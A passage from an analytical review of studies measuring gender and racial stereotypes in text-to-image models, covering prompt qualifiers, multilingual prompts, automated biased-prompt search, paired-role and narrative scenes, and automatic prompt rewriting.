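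Girrbach and colleagues used five openings for each prompt: "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague". The choice of opening had little effect on the overall gender balance. Averaged over all prompts, "an individual" produced slightly more men than the other openings, and "a person" produced slightly more women.

This is good evidence that the choice of opening didn't distort the study's overall results. It is weaker evidence about any one situation, because opposite shifts cancel out. For example, "a colleague" could produce more men in offices and more women in classrooms without changing the average. With 40 images per opening, the margin of error for one prompt on one model is about 15 percentage points either way at an even split, so finding such shifts would require grouping similar prompts. Most of the prompts also don't name a job, so the study provides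 little evidence about whether the opening matters once the prompt contains a word like "nurse".

### Beautiful surgeons and corporate surgeons

Vandewiele and colleagues tested qualifiers that are far from neutral. They generated 100 portraits for each combination of six models, five hospital jobs and five wordings (four with a qualifier and one without), 15,000 images in total. Every prompt began with "high quality, detailed and ultra realistic photography, 4K, HDR", followed by a phrase such as "a corporate portrait of a surgeon". They labelled all the images by hand. The table shows the share of men in the images from FLUX.1-dev.

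| | No qualifier | Neutral | Aesthetic | Beautiful | Corporate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 90% | 79% | 58% | 43% | 96% |
| Hospital director | 20% | 11% | 9% | 2% | 41% |
| Surgeon | 17% | 17% | 7% | 5% | 67% |
| Paramedic | 4% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 37% |
| Nurse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The word "neutral", chosen for its lack of social meaning, is a rough check on whether any extra word would have the same effect. On FLUX.1-dev it changed the share of men by at most 11 points, while "beautiful" changed it by up to 47 and "corporate" by up to 50. But on another model, HiDream-I1-dev, "neutral" lowered the share of men among hospital directors from 72% to 46%.

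The effect of "beautiful" is consistent. Adding it to the prompt lowered the share of men in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and job (excluding nurses). In the other six, all the images showed men whether or not the prompt included the word.

The evidence on the word "corporate" is mixed, although Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that it reinforces male depictions. It raised the share of men for all four jobs on FLUX.1-dev but lowered it by 4 to 10 points for the same jobs on Stable Diffusion XL. On HiDream-I1-dev, the share of men among hospital directors fell from 72% to 25%. The models differ possibly because "corporate portrait" suggests a photo on a company website, and they may associate different people with such photos.

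Nurses didn't change at all. Every one of the 3,000 images of nurses, across six models and five qualifiers, showed a woman.

### A ceiling can hide the effect of a word

Qualifiers rarely seemed to change the gender of the people Qwen-Image generated in this study. At least 99% of its cardiologists, hospital directors and surgeons were men whatever the adjective. But the share of men among its paramedics fell from 100% with no qualifier to 67% with "beautiful", which suggests that the word does affect the model.

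Odds make the effect easier to compare between models. On FLUX.1-dev, adding "beautiful" cut the share of men among cardiologists from 90% to 43%. The odds fell from 9 to 1 to about 0.75 to 1, a factor of about 12. For Qwen-Image's paramedics, the starting odds are uncertain because none of the 100 images showed a woman, but the true share of men was probably at least 97%, or about 32 to 1. Adding the word lowered the share to 67%, or about 2 to 1, so it probably divided the odds by at least 16.

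The same division has very different visible effects depending on the starting point:

| Men without the word | Men after dividing the odds by 12 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

If the true share of men among Qwen-Image's surgeons is 99.9% or higher, a word as powerful as "beautiful" would add at most about one woman per 100 images. The results therefore can't show whether the adjective has no effect on surgeons or its effect is hard to see because the share of men starts so high. Either way, a prompt with one adjective almost always produces a man. The difference would matter for longer prompts, where the effects of several such words could add up.

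Ceiling effects also help explain why ContextBias looks so stable. The roles with published gender figures were ones Kolli and colleagues selected for stability, and most are close to 100% male or female. Such roles are the least likely to show the effect of a reworded prompt.

### Are FLUX.1's paramedics 93% men or 4%?

The sharpest disagreement is over paramedics. Both studies tested four generators with the same or nearly the same names, and they agree fairly well on three of them:

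| Share of men among paramedics | Kolli and colleagues | Vandewiele and colleagues, no qualifier | Vandewiele and colleagues, average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 89% | 82% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 97% | 79% | 67% |
| FLUX.1 | 93% | 4% | 9% |

The two FLUX.1 figures differ by 89 points when neither prompt has a qualifier. Chance can't explain this gap, since each figure is based on at least 100 images. Labelling errors can't either, because Vandewiele and colleagues labelled by hand and GPT-5-mini hardly ever mislabelled gender in its accuracy check.

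The scenes in ContextBias are not the explanation, because its plain prompts for paramedics also produced mostly men. The 93% figure for men combines plain prompts with related and unrelated scenes, so it cannot show this by itself. However, the published test statistics are consistent with groups of 20, 60 and 60 images, and with those sizes, every set of counts that gives the reported result has at least 80% men in each group.

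ContextBias uses the prompt "a photo of a paramedic", while Vandewiele and colleagues use "a portrait of a paramedic". Both add style words, but ContextBias describes its own only as a photographic style descriptor and doesn't give the wording. If it contains something like "professional", it could have the same effect as "corporate". But wording alone would need to have a very large effect. The largest gap between any two qualifiers on FLUX.1-dev was 62 points, and the same differences in template and style words changed the other three generators' results by no more than 18 points.

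Kolli and colleagues also used a negative prompt, a list of things to keep out of the image, such as watermarks and duplicated limbs. FLUX.1-dev normally runs at a guidance setting where negative prompts have no effect, so the negative prompt is an unlikely cause. But the ContextBias paper doesn't list its guidance settings.

The last possible explanation is that the two studies tested different models. FLUX.1 is a family of models, and Vandewiele and colleagues used a compressed version of the "dev" variant. Kolli and colleagues write only "FLUX.1" and cite the paper on FLUX.1 Kontext, a variant that can also edit existing images, so they may have used Kontext. A difference in models seems the most likely explanation because FLUX.1 is the only generator on which the studies disagree. But FLUX.1-dev is also unusually sensitive to wording, so the published details aren't enough to confirm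 this.

A small experiment could test how much the model variant and each part of the prompt contribute to the gap between 93% and 4%. It would generate 100 images of paramedics on each named FLUX.1 variant with each study's full prompt, then swap the template, the style words and the negative prompt between the prompts one at a time. Until someone runs it, neither percentage can safely be applied to FLUX.1 in general.

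### Five templates and a doubtful detector

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, varied the whole template instead of one adjective. They tested 20 occupations on four versions of Stable Diffusion, with 20 images for each of these prompts:

- "a photo of a {occupation}"
- "a professional photograph of a {occupation} at work"
- "a realistic image of a {occupation} in a workplace setting"
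- "a person working as a {occupation}"
- "a headshot of a {occupation}"

An occupation's share of men varied across the five templates, and the average standard deviation rose from 9.6 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 12.0 for both 2.1 and XL, and to 13.3 for 3 Medium.

Much of this spread is noise. If all five templates were equivalent, samples of 20 images would still produce a standard deviation of about 9 points for an occupation that was 75% male, and about 6 points for one that was 90% male. Gupta and Brown used the same 20 seeds throughout, which may have reduced the noise a little.

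Noise doesn't easily explain the increase from the oldest version to the newest. Noise is greatest for occupations near an even split, and the average distance from an even split was almost the same for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (28.9 points) and 3 Medium (29.1). Some of the increase may therefore be real, but it is based on four models and the paper gives no margin of error for it.

These templates differ in framing and setting as well as wording, because "headshot" specifies a close-up and "at work" describes a scene. Even a real difference between their results therefore wouldn't show that synonyms matter.

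The results for nurses raise doubts about the labels as well. Gupta and Brown report that 40% of the nurses generated by Stable Diffusion XL were men, but Vandewiele and colleagues found no men among 500 nurses from the same model, and Kolli and colleagues found about 1%. Gupta and Brown ran the model at 512 × 512 pixels, a quarter of the area it was designed for, which may have degraded the faces or changed who appeared in the images. They also set their detector, DeepFace, to assign a gender even when it couldn't find a face. One of the researchers checked 50 random images and agreed with DeepFace on 48, but DeepFace would have labeled only about a dozen of them "woman".

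DeepFace may mistake women for men more often in workplace scenes, where faces are smaller, than in headshots. If so, changing the template would seem to change the person's gender when it only changes the framing. That error would mostly affect occupations with many women, and Gupta and Brown found that traditionally female occupations were more sensitive to the template than male ones. Male occupations may also have varied less because some had little room to vary, since programmers and construction workers were at least 97% male on every version.

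### Naming a job and describing it

A prompt can also describe a job without naming it. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali, 2026) compares two Midjourney prompts for each of 67 occupations, one that names the job ("portrait of a doctor") and one that describes it ("someone who helps people in hospital"). Men appeared in 82.1% of the images when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when the prompt described it.

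When the prompt described the job instead of giving its title, 13 occupations changed from a man to a woman, including architect, astronaut and firefighter. Only two, florist and interior designer, changed the other way. Kamali and colleagues conclude that descriptions reduce the male default, and a statistical test confirms that the difference between 13 and 2 is unlikely to be chance. But the titles had produced five times as many men as women. About 24% of the men became women, and 18% of the women became men. The results therefore also fit the simpler explanation that leaving out the title weakens the link between job and gender in both directions.

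With one image per prompt, the study provides almost no evidence about any single occupation. A description can also fit more than one job. "Someone who helps people in hospital" might be a nurse, so a woman in that image doesn't show that the model has become less likely to draw a doctor as a man.

Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, made a larger comparison with more precise descriptions. Their benchmark, MAGBIG, covers 150 occupations, and its description of an accountant is "a person who manages finances for others as a profession". They generated 100 images per prompt on five models and scored gender bias as

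MAD = average over prompts of |share of one gender − 0.5|

The score is 0 if every prompt gives an even gender split and 0.5 if every prompt gives only one gender. A model that chose gender at random would score about 0.04 with 100 images per prompt. Descriptions often lowered the score, especially in French and on the model AltDiffusion, but the score stayed well above the random level.

The descriptions changed the composition of the images as well as the gender of the people in them. Prompts with a job title mostly produced close portraits, while descriptions often produced people doing something in front of a prominent background. The models also needed more attempts to produce 100 visible faces from descriptions. MultiFusion, for example, needed 122 instead of 109. The missing title, the wider shot and the new scene could each have reduced the bias, and MAGBIG can't separate their effects.

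### The same job in nine languages

For MAGBIG, Friedrich and colleagues also translated their prompts from English into eight languages, including Arabic, German, Japanese and Spanish, and had native speakers check the results. An exact paraphrase is impossible in some languages. For example, the English "doctor" doesn't specify a gender, while the German "Doktor" is grammatically masculine but can refer to a doctor of any gender. With the same model and seed, the two words produced nearly identical images except for the person's apparent gender.

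The models showed bias in every language they supported. The amount of bias varied between languages but did not clearly depend on grammatical gender. MultiFusion was considerably more biased in Spanish than in French, although both languages have masculine and feminine job titles. Prompts in English, where job titles are mostly neutral, and in Chinese, which has no grammatical gender, also produced strong bias.

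German writers sometimes use a "gender star" to include everyone, as in "Jurist*in" for a lawyer. Using it in prompts lowered the bias score slightly. In individual images, it could change a man into a woman, but usually not the reverse. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to how the text encoder splits the word. It splits "Jurist*in" into a masculine stem, a star and a feminine ending, and the feminine form "Juristin" into the same pieces without the star, so the model receives almost the same input for the supposedly neutral word as for the feminine one.

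Bias scores were lowest, and close to random, in languages the models didn't officially support, but the images in those languages often had little to do with the prompt. Some prompts needed thousands of attempts to produce 100 faces. If a model can't link the word for "nurse" to the job, its images won't reflect stereotypes about nurses, so a low score indicates less bias only if the images still show the job.

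Like Bias Intensity, the score does not measure the direction of bias. Comparing languages job by job would show whether translation ever reverses a stereotype or only makes it stronger or weaker.

### Searching for the most biased wording

These studies all chose their wordings in advance. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* instead searches for natural-sounding prompts that skew the images as much as possible without naming a gender. Its method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, has a language model write each prompt a piece at a time, with instructions not to mention gender or use gendered pronouns.

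To search for prompts that produce men, the method works as follows:

1. The language model proposes about 100 ways to continue the ten best unfinished prompts.
2. The image model partly processes each candidate with ten different starting noises. A small classifier estimates from its internal activations how likely the finished image is to show a man.
3. Each candidate gets the score log P(prompt) + λ log P(man). The first term rewards natural language, the second rewards bias, and λ sets the balance between them.
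4. The ten highest-scoring candidates go into the next round, until the prompt is complete or reaches 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

The researchers generated 100 prompts per search, discarded those that revealed the person's gender, and made ten images from each of the rest. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts from the language model alone gave 69% men. Telling the language model to bias the images towards men raised the share to 85%, and the full search raised it to 91%. The search made a bigger difference for women, whose share rose from 27% with ordinary prompts to 46% with an instruction to bias the images towards women and 66% with the search.

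They also fixed the occupation and searched in both directions:

| Occupation | Men, ordinary prompts | Men, search for men | Women, search for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 73% | 84% | 68% |
| Scientist | 69% | 83% | 64% |
| Doctor | 67% | 82% | 78% |
| Artist | 62% | 77% | 70% |
| Librarian | 53% | 75% | 75% |
| Nurse | 40% | 61% | 87% |

So this model can make even engineers or nurses mostly male or mostly female, depending on the rest of the prompt. Some of the words are similar to the qualifiers that Vandewiele and colleagues tested. Artists were 58% men with the plain prompt, 79% men with "focusing intently" and 84% women with "ethereally beautiful".

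These prompts add details rather than just rewording the original. One engineer was "mentally focusing on a complex design problem", and another was serving cake in a red dress with a pearl. The dress nearly specifies a woman, so an image of a woman is little evidence of a hidden stereotype. The filter for gendered prompts also missed some, including a published example that describes a doctor "deeply committed to her patient's well-being". More restrained additions, such as "with intense focus", are better evidence. The researchers report that this phrase raised the share of men among scientists from 65% to 95%.

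The search also worked on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had trained to be less biased. This model generated 49% men on a standard set of occupational prompts, but 76% on the prompts from the search. Further training on prompts like these seems to help. After it, a new search resulted in 47% men, compared with 71% after the same amount of further training on ordinary occupational prompts.

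Results on newer models are less clear. On Stable Diffusion XL, the search reached 95% men in one direction and 83% women in the other. But on FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, simply telling the language model to write biased prompts worked better:

| | Men, instruction only | Men, best search | Women, instruction only | Women, best search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 81% | 68% | 68% | 53% |
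| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79% | 71% | 47% | 36% |

The researchers could test only one starting noise per candidate on these two models instead of ten, so the estimates guiding the search were much noisier. Its weaker results therefore don't show that the newer models are harder to skew. The instruction alone made FLUX.1's images mostly male or mostly female.

This kind of search shows how much wording can change a model's images, but not how often ordinary users write such prompts. Researchers would need a sample of real prompts to find that out. They could then compare the images those prompts produce with images from the same prompts without the descriptive words.

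## What happens when an image shows several people or tells a story?

A model that draws women as half of its chief executives in single portraits may still draw the executive as a man when the picture also includes an assistant. The two people then have to look different, and drawing one man and one woman is an easy way to do that. If the man is always the executive, counting the people would still give equal numbers of women and men, even though every picture follows the stereotype.

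### The CEO and the assistant

In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) built the Paired Stereotype Test to measure gender stereotypes in images of two people. They paired 20 occupations associated with men, such as sheriff and mover, with 20 associated with women, such as secretary and hairdresser. They wrote prompts such as "one CEO on the left and one assistant on the right" for all 400 pairs, in both orders. For comparison, they generated three images of each occupation alone. Three crowdworkers judged whether each person looked masculine or feminine.

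Each person who matches the stereotype for the job counts as +1 and each person who doesn't as −1. The average, multiplied by 100, is the Stereotype Score. Random genders would score about 0, and a score of 50 means that 75% of people match. On OpenAI's DALL·E 3, the score was 10 for single people and 47 for pairs. Converting the scores for each kind of job into shares of women shows where the rise came from:

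| Share who looked like women | Alone | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs associated with women | 75% | 73% |
| Jobs associated with men | 65% | 25% |

The overall score is the gap between the two rows, so the low score for single images means only that the job made little difference to the gender shown. About 70% of those images showed women. In pairs, the share of men hardly changed for jobs associated with women but rose from 35% to 75% for the other jobs. The 35% comes from only 60 images, but its margin of error is about 12 points, far less than the 40-point rise.

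Adding a second person might have changed the result even without a contrast between the jobs. Wan and Chang never paired a sheriff with a mover, so their test can't separate the two effects. Automatic prompt rewriting may also have added women to single portraits more often than to pairs.

Another version of the test compared different ranks within the same industry, such as an accounting manager and an assistant. The score rose from 5 for images of one person to 19 for images of pairs. Men held 36% of the senior roles in the single-person images and 60% in the pairs.

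These results are for one model, which OpenAI has since replaced. Wan and Chang also tried Stable Diffusion 2, but it failed to draw most of the pairs.

### Newer models draw more balanced groups

Nobody seems to have repeated the paired test on current models. The closest evidence comes from Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026), in *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*. They took 25 prompts from the lecture topics of university courses and generated ten images of each with OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4. Some prompts produced a lone engineer and others a team. Adding up the published counts gives:

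| | Men | Women | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2, alone | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT Image 2, in groups | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| Imagen 4, alone | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| Imagen 4, in groups | 64% | 20% | 16% |

Nearly all of GPT Image 2's lone engineers are men, but its groups of engineers are close to evenly split between men and women. In Imagen 4's images, men make up 76% of lone engineers and 64% of engineers in groups, but part of this drop occurs because the groups include more people whose gender is unclear. Among engineers whose gender is clear, the share of men falls only from 83% to 76%.

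The group prompts also cover different topics from the single ones. For example, one describes an agile team rather than an engineer debugging a project. The counts don't record who is leading, typing or taking notes. A team could be half women and still have a man at the whiteboard in every picture. The much larger study by Girrbach and colleagues can't provide this information, because they discarded images that showed both women and men.

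### Who needs help and who gives it?

Scenes with two people can also stereotype what each person does. In the 2023 and 2024 tests in *Reinforcing Stereotypes in Health Care Through Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, the prompt "nurse taking care of a patient" produced nurses who held hands and gave comfort but no medical treatment.

*EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences in 4,200 images of emergencies. Seven models generated the images from prompts for six situations, including a drowning, an apartment fire and a fall on a subway platform. Each prompt described the reaction of a "nearby person". Three vision-language models labelled the person in danger and the nearest bystander by majority vote. In a sample of 400 images, their labels for behaviour matched human labels about 88% of the time.

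When the prompt didn't specify anyone's gender, age or skin tone, most people in both roles were men:

| | Person in danger | Nearest bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 69% |
| Older people | 8% | 3% |
| People with dark skin | 5% | 6% |

Gender was further from an even split in emergency scenes (27 points on average) than in matched everyday scenes (15 points). Tang and colleagues used an even split as their reference, so these figures don't show whether the models exaggerate the gender imbalance in real accident statistics.

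Men are a majority of the bystanders and an even larger majority of the people in danger, so the overall pattern isn't the familiar one of a man saving a woman. But the published figures describe each role separately, so they don't show how often a man helps a woman or a woman helps a man.

A second set of prompts specified the bystander's gender, age or skin tone. A bystander counted as helping only if the image showed a clear act, such as reaching for the person, using rescue equipment or making a phone call. Men helped in 61.5% of images and women in 55.6%, and the difference was largest for physical intervention. People with dark skin helped slightly more often (66.9%) than those with light or medium skin (62.8% and 62.3%). According to the paper's text, middle-aged people were the age group most likely to help, but its table lists 61.6% for them and 64.9% for older people.

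These gaps are small. If each group had one prompt per situation, it had at most 420 images, and chance could produce a difference of 6 or 7 points. One model may also account for much of the gender gap. The published score for ByteDance's Seedream 5 implies that one gender helped about 2.6 times as often as the other, compared with 1.1 times for GPT-Image-1.5. So the evidence that men dominate emergency scenes is much stronger than the evidence that models in general make women less helpful.

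### Black doctors and white children

In pictures of aid, a stereotype can determine both who is shown helping and who is shown suffering. According to Oxford's Ethox Centre, the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev and two colleagues tried to reverse the usual roles in 2023 by prompting Midjourney 5.1 for Black African doctors or traditional healers caring for sick white children. One such prompt produced a white doctor helping Black children.

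Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) reports that almost all the children in the images were Black, and that Alenichev estimated the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 images. Only one image in the experiment, from the prompts about healers, showed a Black person caring for a white child. Yet Midjourney could draw Black African doctors or suffering white children when the prompt asked for only one of the two. Alenichev stressed that the experiment wasn't a rigorous study.

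Later reports describe similar images. The Guardian's *Google's AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised 'white saviour' visuals* describes a test that ran the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" tens of times. All but two of the images showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Some images also included the logos of large charities.

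At a panel in February 2026, Alenichev presented a case in which Midjourney finally produced a Black doctor with white children. According to panellist Reda Sadki, further iterations then returned to a white doctor and Black children. Sadki gives no count, so the account shows only that this can happen.

Such images already reach the public. PetaPixel's *Aid Agencies Are Using AI Images Instead of Real Photos* (2025) reports that Plan International had posted a video containing AI imagery, and that the United Nations took down an AI video "re-enacting" sexual violence in conflict after the Guardian contacted it.

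### Do the models just mix people up?

Image models often attach a feature or an action to the wrong person for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, such as word order. In *Order Is Not Layout*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with prompts that named two subjects but gave no positions. GPT-Image put the first-named subject on the left about 93% of the time.

The order also affected who did what when the models edited an existing picture. GPT-Image gave each of two subjects the correct action 94% of the time when the prompt named them from left to right, but 80% of the time when the order was reversed. The other seven models with published editing results also did worse with the reversed order, by 4 to 11 points.

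Such errors can't explain the results of the paired test. Its prompts don't mention gender, so DALL·E 3 can't attach a stated gender to the wrong person. They also state who stands where, and each pair appears in both orders. If DALL·E 3 still sometimes swapped the CEO and the assistant at random, the annotators would label the wrong person and the score would move towards 0, hiding part of the stereotype.

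Confusion is more plausible in Alenichev's experiment, because the prompts specified race for both the doctor and the children. But swapping the two races would produce white doctors, and only about 6% of the doctors were white. In most of the images everyone was Black. Midjourney may have applied "Black African" to the children as well as the doctor, or it may associate poor, sick children in medical scenes with Africa.

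A prompt for white Norwegian doctors treating Black children would help distinguish between these explanations. The children should often appear white if the model applies the first description to everyone, but should stay Black if the association with Africa is responsible.

A learned association can also cause errors that look like confusion. In *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) tested ten actions, such as chasing and feeding, in both a common direction and a rare one. When prompted for a mouse chasing a cat, models tended to draw a cat chasing a mouse. But they could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which is also rare, so they were able to make the mouse the chaser and failed when the reverse scene was familiar. Malakouti and Kovashka attribute the failure to the many training images of cats chasing mice.

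Their method would also work for scenes in which one person helps another. If a model can draw a Black doctor treating a white businessman but not one treating a poor white child, the failure doesn't come from a general inability to keep two descriptions separate.

The best evidence against confusion comes from prompts that leave race open. Michigan Public reports that 148 of 150 patients generated for a prompt like "HIV patient receiving care" were Black. In the Guardian's example, the word "Africa" can explain why the children are Black, but not why the volunteer is almost always a white woman. "Volunteer" may suggest a visitor from abroad, so a prompt for a local teacher or nurse would be a stricter test of the stereotype.

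### Photos, storyboards and comics

A story has to establish who does what, which a photo can leave open. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that describe two people and a situation without specifying each person's role. In one, a grandson and his grandfather try to book an Uber, and one of them struggles with the app. The 70 English and 70 Korean prompts covered age, disability, gender, physical appearance, race and nationality, religion, and socioeconomic status.

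Six models rendered each prompt as a realistic photo, a rough storyboard without text and a four-panel comic. The researchers judged by hand whether each image followed the stereotype (the grandfather struggles), reversed it or left the question open. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 390 images. An automatic judge, Gemini-3.5-Flash, matched the human labels on only 69.5% of the images from commercial models.

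Those commercial models were GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro. Park and colleagues report that, on average, 25.9% of the models' photos followed the stereotype, and that the rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. The table's figures differ slightly because they average the published results for each model and language.

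| | Followed the stereotype | Reversed it | Left it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 26% | 11% | 62% |
| Storyboard | 37% | 25% | 38% |
| Comic | 44% | 37% | 18% |

Comics follow the stereotype more often than photos do, largely because comics usually either follow or reverse it. They also reverse it more than three times as often as photos. Among images that do either, 70% of the photos follow the stereotype, compared with 54% of the comics. GPT-Image-2's English comics reversed it slightly more often (43%) than they followed it (40%).

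Someone who generates comics will therefore see more stereotyped stories, but the format doesn't seem to strengthen the models' bias towards the stereotype. The comparison is imperfect because the few photos that either follow or reverse the stereotype may come from the prompts with the strongest stereotypes. The formats also differ in drawing style, number of panels and use of text. Testing a single-panel cartoon and a wordless comic as well would help show which of these differences matters.

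The two open models, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL, followed the stereotype in at most 9% of images in any format and language. About 94% of their images left the question open, mostly because the models failed to depict the people and situation in the prompt, so the low rate isn't a sign of fairness. Some Korean prompts produced Japanese-style pictures or unrelated food.

The commercial models also followed the stereotype 7.2 points more often when prompted in Korean than in English. Outputs for Korean prompts often had Western backgrounds, overly traditional East Asian imagery or text that mixed Korean with other languages.

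### Excuses, captions and recurring symbols

Counting which character fails can miss how the story explains the failure. In one prompt for a comic, an optometrist and a truck driver agree to help their church raise money, and one of them fails. When the truck driver failed, the images showed confusion or incompetence, but when the optometrist failed, the reason was a busy schedule. The scoring counts the optometrist's failure as a reversal of the stereotype, even though the story excuses it. The number of reversals may therefore make the comics look more balanced than they are.

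Another prompt compared a blind person with a nurse without specifying which of them relied on others. When the images showed the blind person as dependent, that person needed practical help with everyday tasks. When they showed the nurse as dependent, the nurse was a woman who was emotionally vulnerable or relied on a man, so these images reversed the stereotype about disability but introduced one about gender.

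Words can state a trait that a photo only hints at. One photo suggested mental illness through purple hair and one storyboard through a close-up of drinks, while a comic stated it in speech bubbles and narration. Some captions were meant to reject a stereotype, with mixed success. According to one, a man had lost out on a job "not only because of his facial tattoos", which implies that the tattoos were part of the reason.

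Some visual symbols recurred across photos, storyboards and comics, much as welders in ContextBias kept their gloves in unrelated scenes. The images showed creative people with light bulbs and colourful or casual clothes, North Korean defectors in military-style or worn-out clothing, and Christians with crosses. Park and colleagues identified these patterns by grouping their notes on the images and don't report how often each symbol appeared.

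They also made 24 videos with OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, using three of the situations. The blind person had sunglasses and a white cane, and the truck driver wore a baseball cap and a rumpled checked shirt. After the truck driver failed, Veo added canned laughter. But in seven of the eight videos about the blind person and the nurse, the nurse was the one who relied on others.

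## Do diversity instructions and automatic prompt rewriting hold across prompts?

Asking for a more diverse range of people often changes who appears in generated images, but the size and even the direction of the change depend on the model and the rest of the prompt. Many products also rewrite the prompt before generating an image, so the image model may never receive the words the user or auditor typed.

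### Prompts that the user didn't write

According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, a chat model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises each prompt before a GPT Image model draws it. The guide's example asks for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt states that the otter is wearing the scarf and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool, which is on by default for several versions of Imagen 3 and 4. In its example, a raccoon in "formal clothes" gets a tuxedo, a white shirt and a bow tie.

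Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* lists more diverse images among the goals of DALL·E 3's automatic prompt rewriting. Customers of Microsoft's cloud service couldn't switch the rewriting off, and Microsoft retired the model in March 2026.

Rewriting can also add stereotypes. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) had the language model Qwen2.5-7B expand prompts that named only an occupation. It turned "a credit analyst" into a woman in her late twenties in a black suit and white blouse, and "a cab driver" into a man with a weathered face and a worn leather jacket. It gave "an acupuncturist" a white lab coat. If an audit then found white coats on acupuncturists, the coats might have come entirely from the rewritten prompt rather than the image model.

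A rewriter can also hide the image model's bias. Suppose an image model draws 95% of mechanics as men. A rewriter adds "woman" to 40% of the prompts, adds "man" to 20% and leaves gender unspecified in the other 40%. If the model follows the added words, men make up 20% + 0.95 × 40% = 58% of the images. An auditor would find the product fairly balanced, but the balance could disappear in a scene where the rewriter stops adding "woman".

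An auditor can separate the two by saving the rewritten prompts and counting the genders and garments in the text before looking at any images. OpenAI returns the revised prompt with each image. Google Cloud returns it only when the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, but it lets developers turn the rewriter off. Newer features add more steps between the prompt and the image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and reason about a basic prompt before generating an image.

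### Longer descriptions and less varied people

Park, An and colleagues built a benchmark, CompBias, to test how bias changes as prompts become more detailed. It has 256 occupations, each with a prompt at four levels:

1. the occupation alone ("a botanist")
2. the occupation with one demographic attribute ("an Asian botanist")
3. the same with an activity ("an Asian botanist is listening to music")
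4. a long description that Qwen2.5-7B wrote from the occupation alone

The researchers generated ten images per prompt with each of eight models. A vision-language model labelled gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, and the researchers left out any attribute that the prompt specified. The bias score is the distance from equal shares of every category, scaled so that 1 means every image has the same label. The table gives results for six of the models, using labels from InternVL3.

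| | Occupation | With attribute | With activity | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.756 | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.841 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.805 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.851 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.848 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.881 |

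Adding an activity changed the score by at most 0.026, and the score fell on two models. This fits the earlier evidence that a new scene changes the people in an image relatively little, though some of the activities here suit the job and others don't.

Naming one attribute can make the others more uniform. On SANA and Qwen-Image, the score for ethnicity rose by about 0.1 between the first two levels. For example, the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

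All six models scored higher on expanded prompts than on bare occupations, but the study design probably exaggerates the effect. Each occupation has only one expanded prompt, so all ten images of the credit analyst start from the same description of a young woman. A product that rewrites the prompt for every request might describe a woman one time and a man the next. Generating images from ten separate rewrites per occupation would show how much of the increase remains.

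### What the system prompt contributes

SANA and Qwen-Image use a language model to process the prompt, while the other four models use simpler text encoders. The language model also receives a system prompt, an instruction included with every request. Qwen-Image's instruction is to describe the colour, shape, size and texture of objects, and it doesn't mention people.

Park, An and colleagues conclude that models of this kind are more biased, partly because of their system prompts. The comparison depends on how they measure bias. With GPT-4o as the labelling model, SANA scored 0.859, below FLUX.1 Kontext at 0.886. With finer age categories, SANA scored slightly below both FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Qwen-Image had the highest score in both checks.

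When the researchers had the language model write out its interpretation of a neutral prompt, it used far fewer gendered words without the system prompt. But deleting the system prompt lowered the bias in the images only from 0.902 to 0.890 on Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 on SANA, so most of the bias must come from elsewhere.

Their proposed fix, FairPro, replaces the system prompt instead of deleting it. The language model identifies stereotypes the user's prompt might evoke and writes a new system prompt to counter them. This lowered the overall score to 0.844 on Qwen-Image and 0.790 on SANA. For gender, Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.925 to 0.816. If every prompt had the same split and the score uses the usual Euclidean distance, one gender's share would have fallen from about 95% to 87%.

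The gender results by level show how well the fix holds up as prompts change:

| Gender score | Occupation | With attribute | With activity | Expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA, default | 0.899 | 0.940 | 0.921 | 0.941 |
| SANA, FairPro | 0.676 | 0.763 | 0.809 | 0.833 |
| Qwen-Image, default | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.936 | 0.963 |
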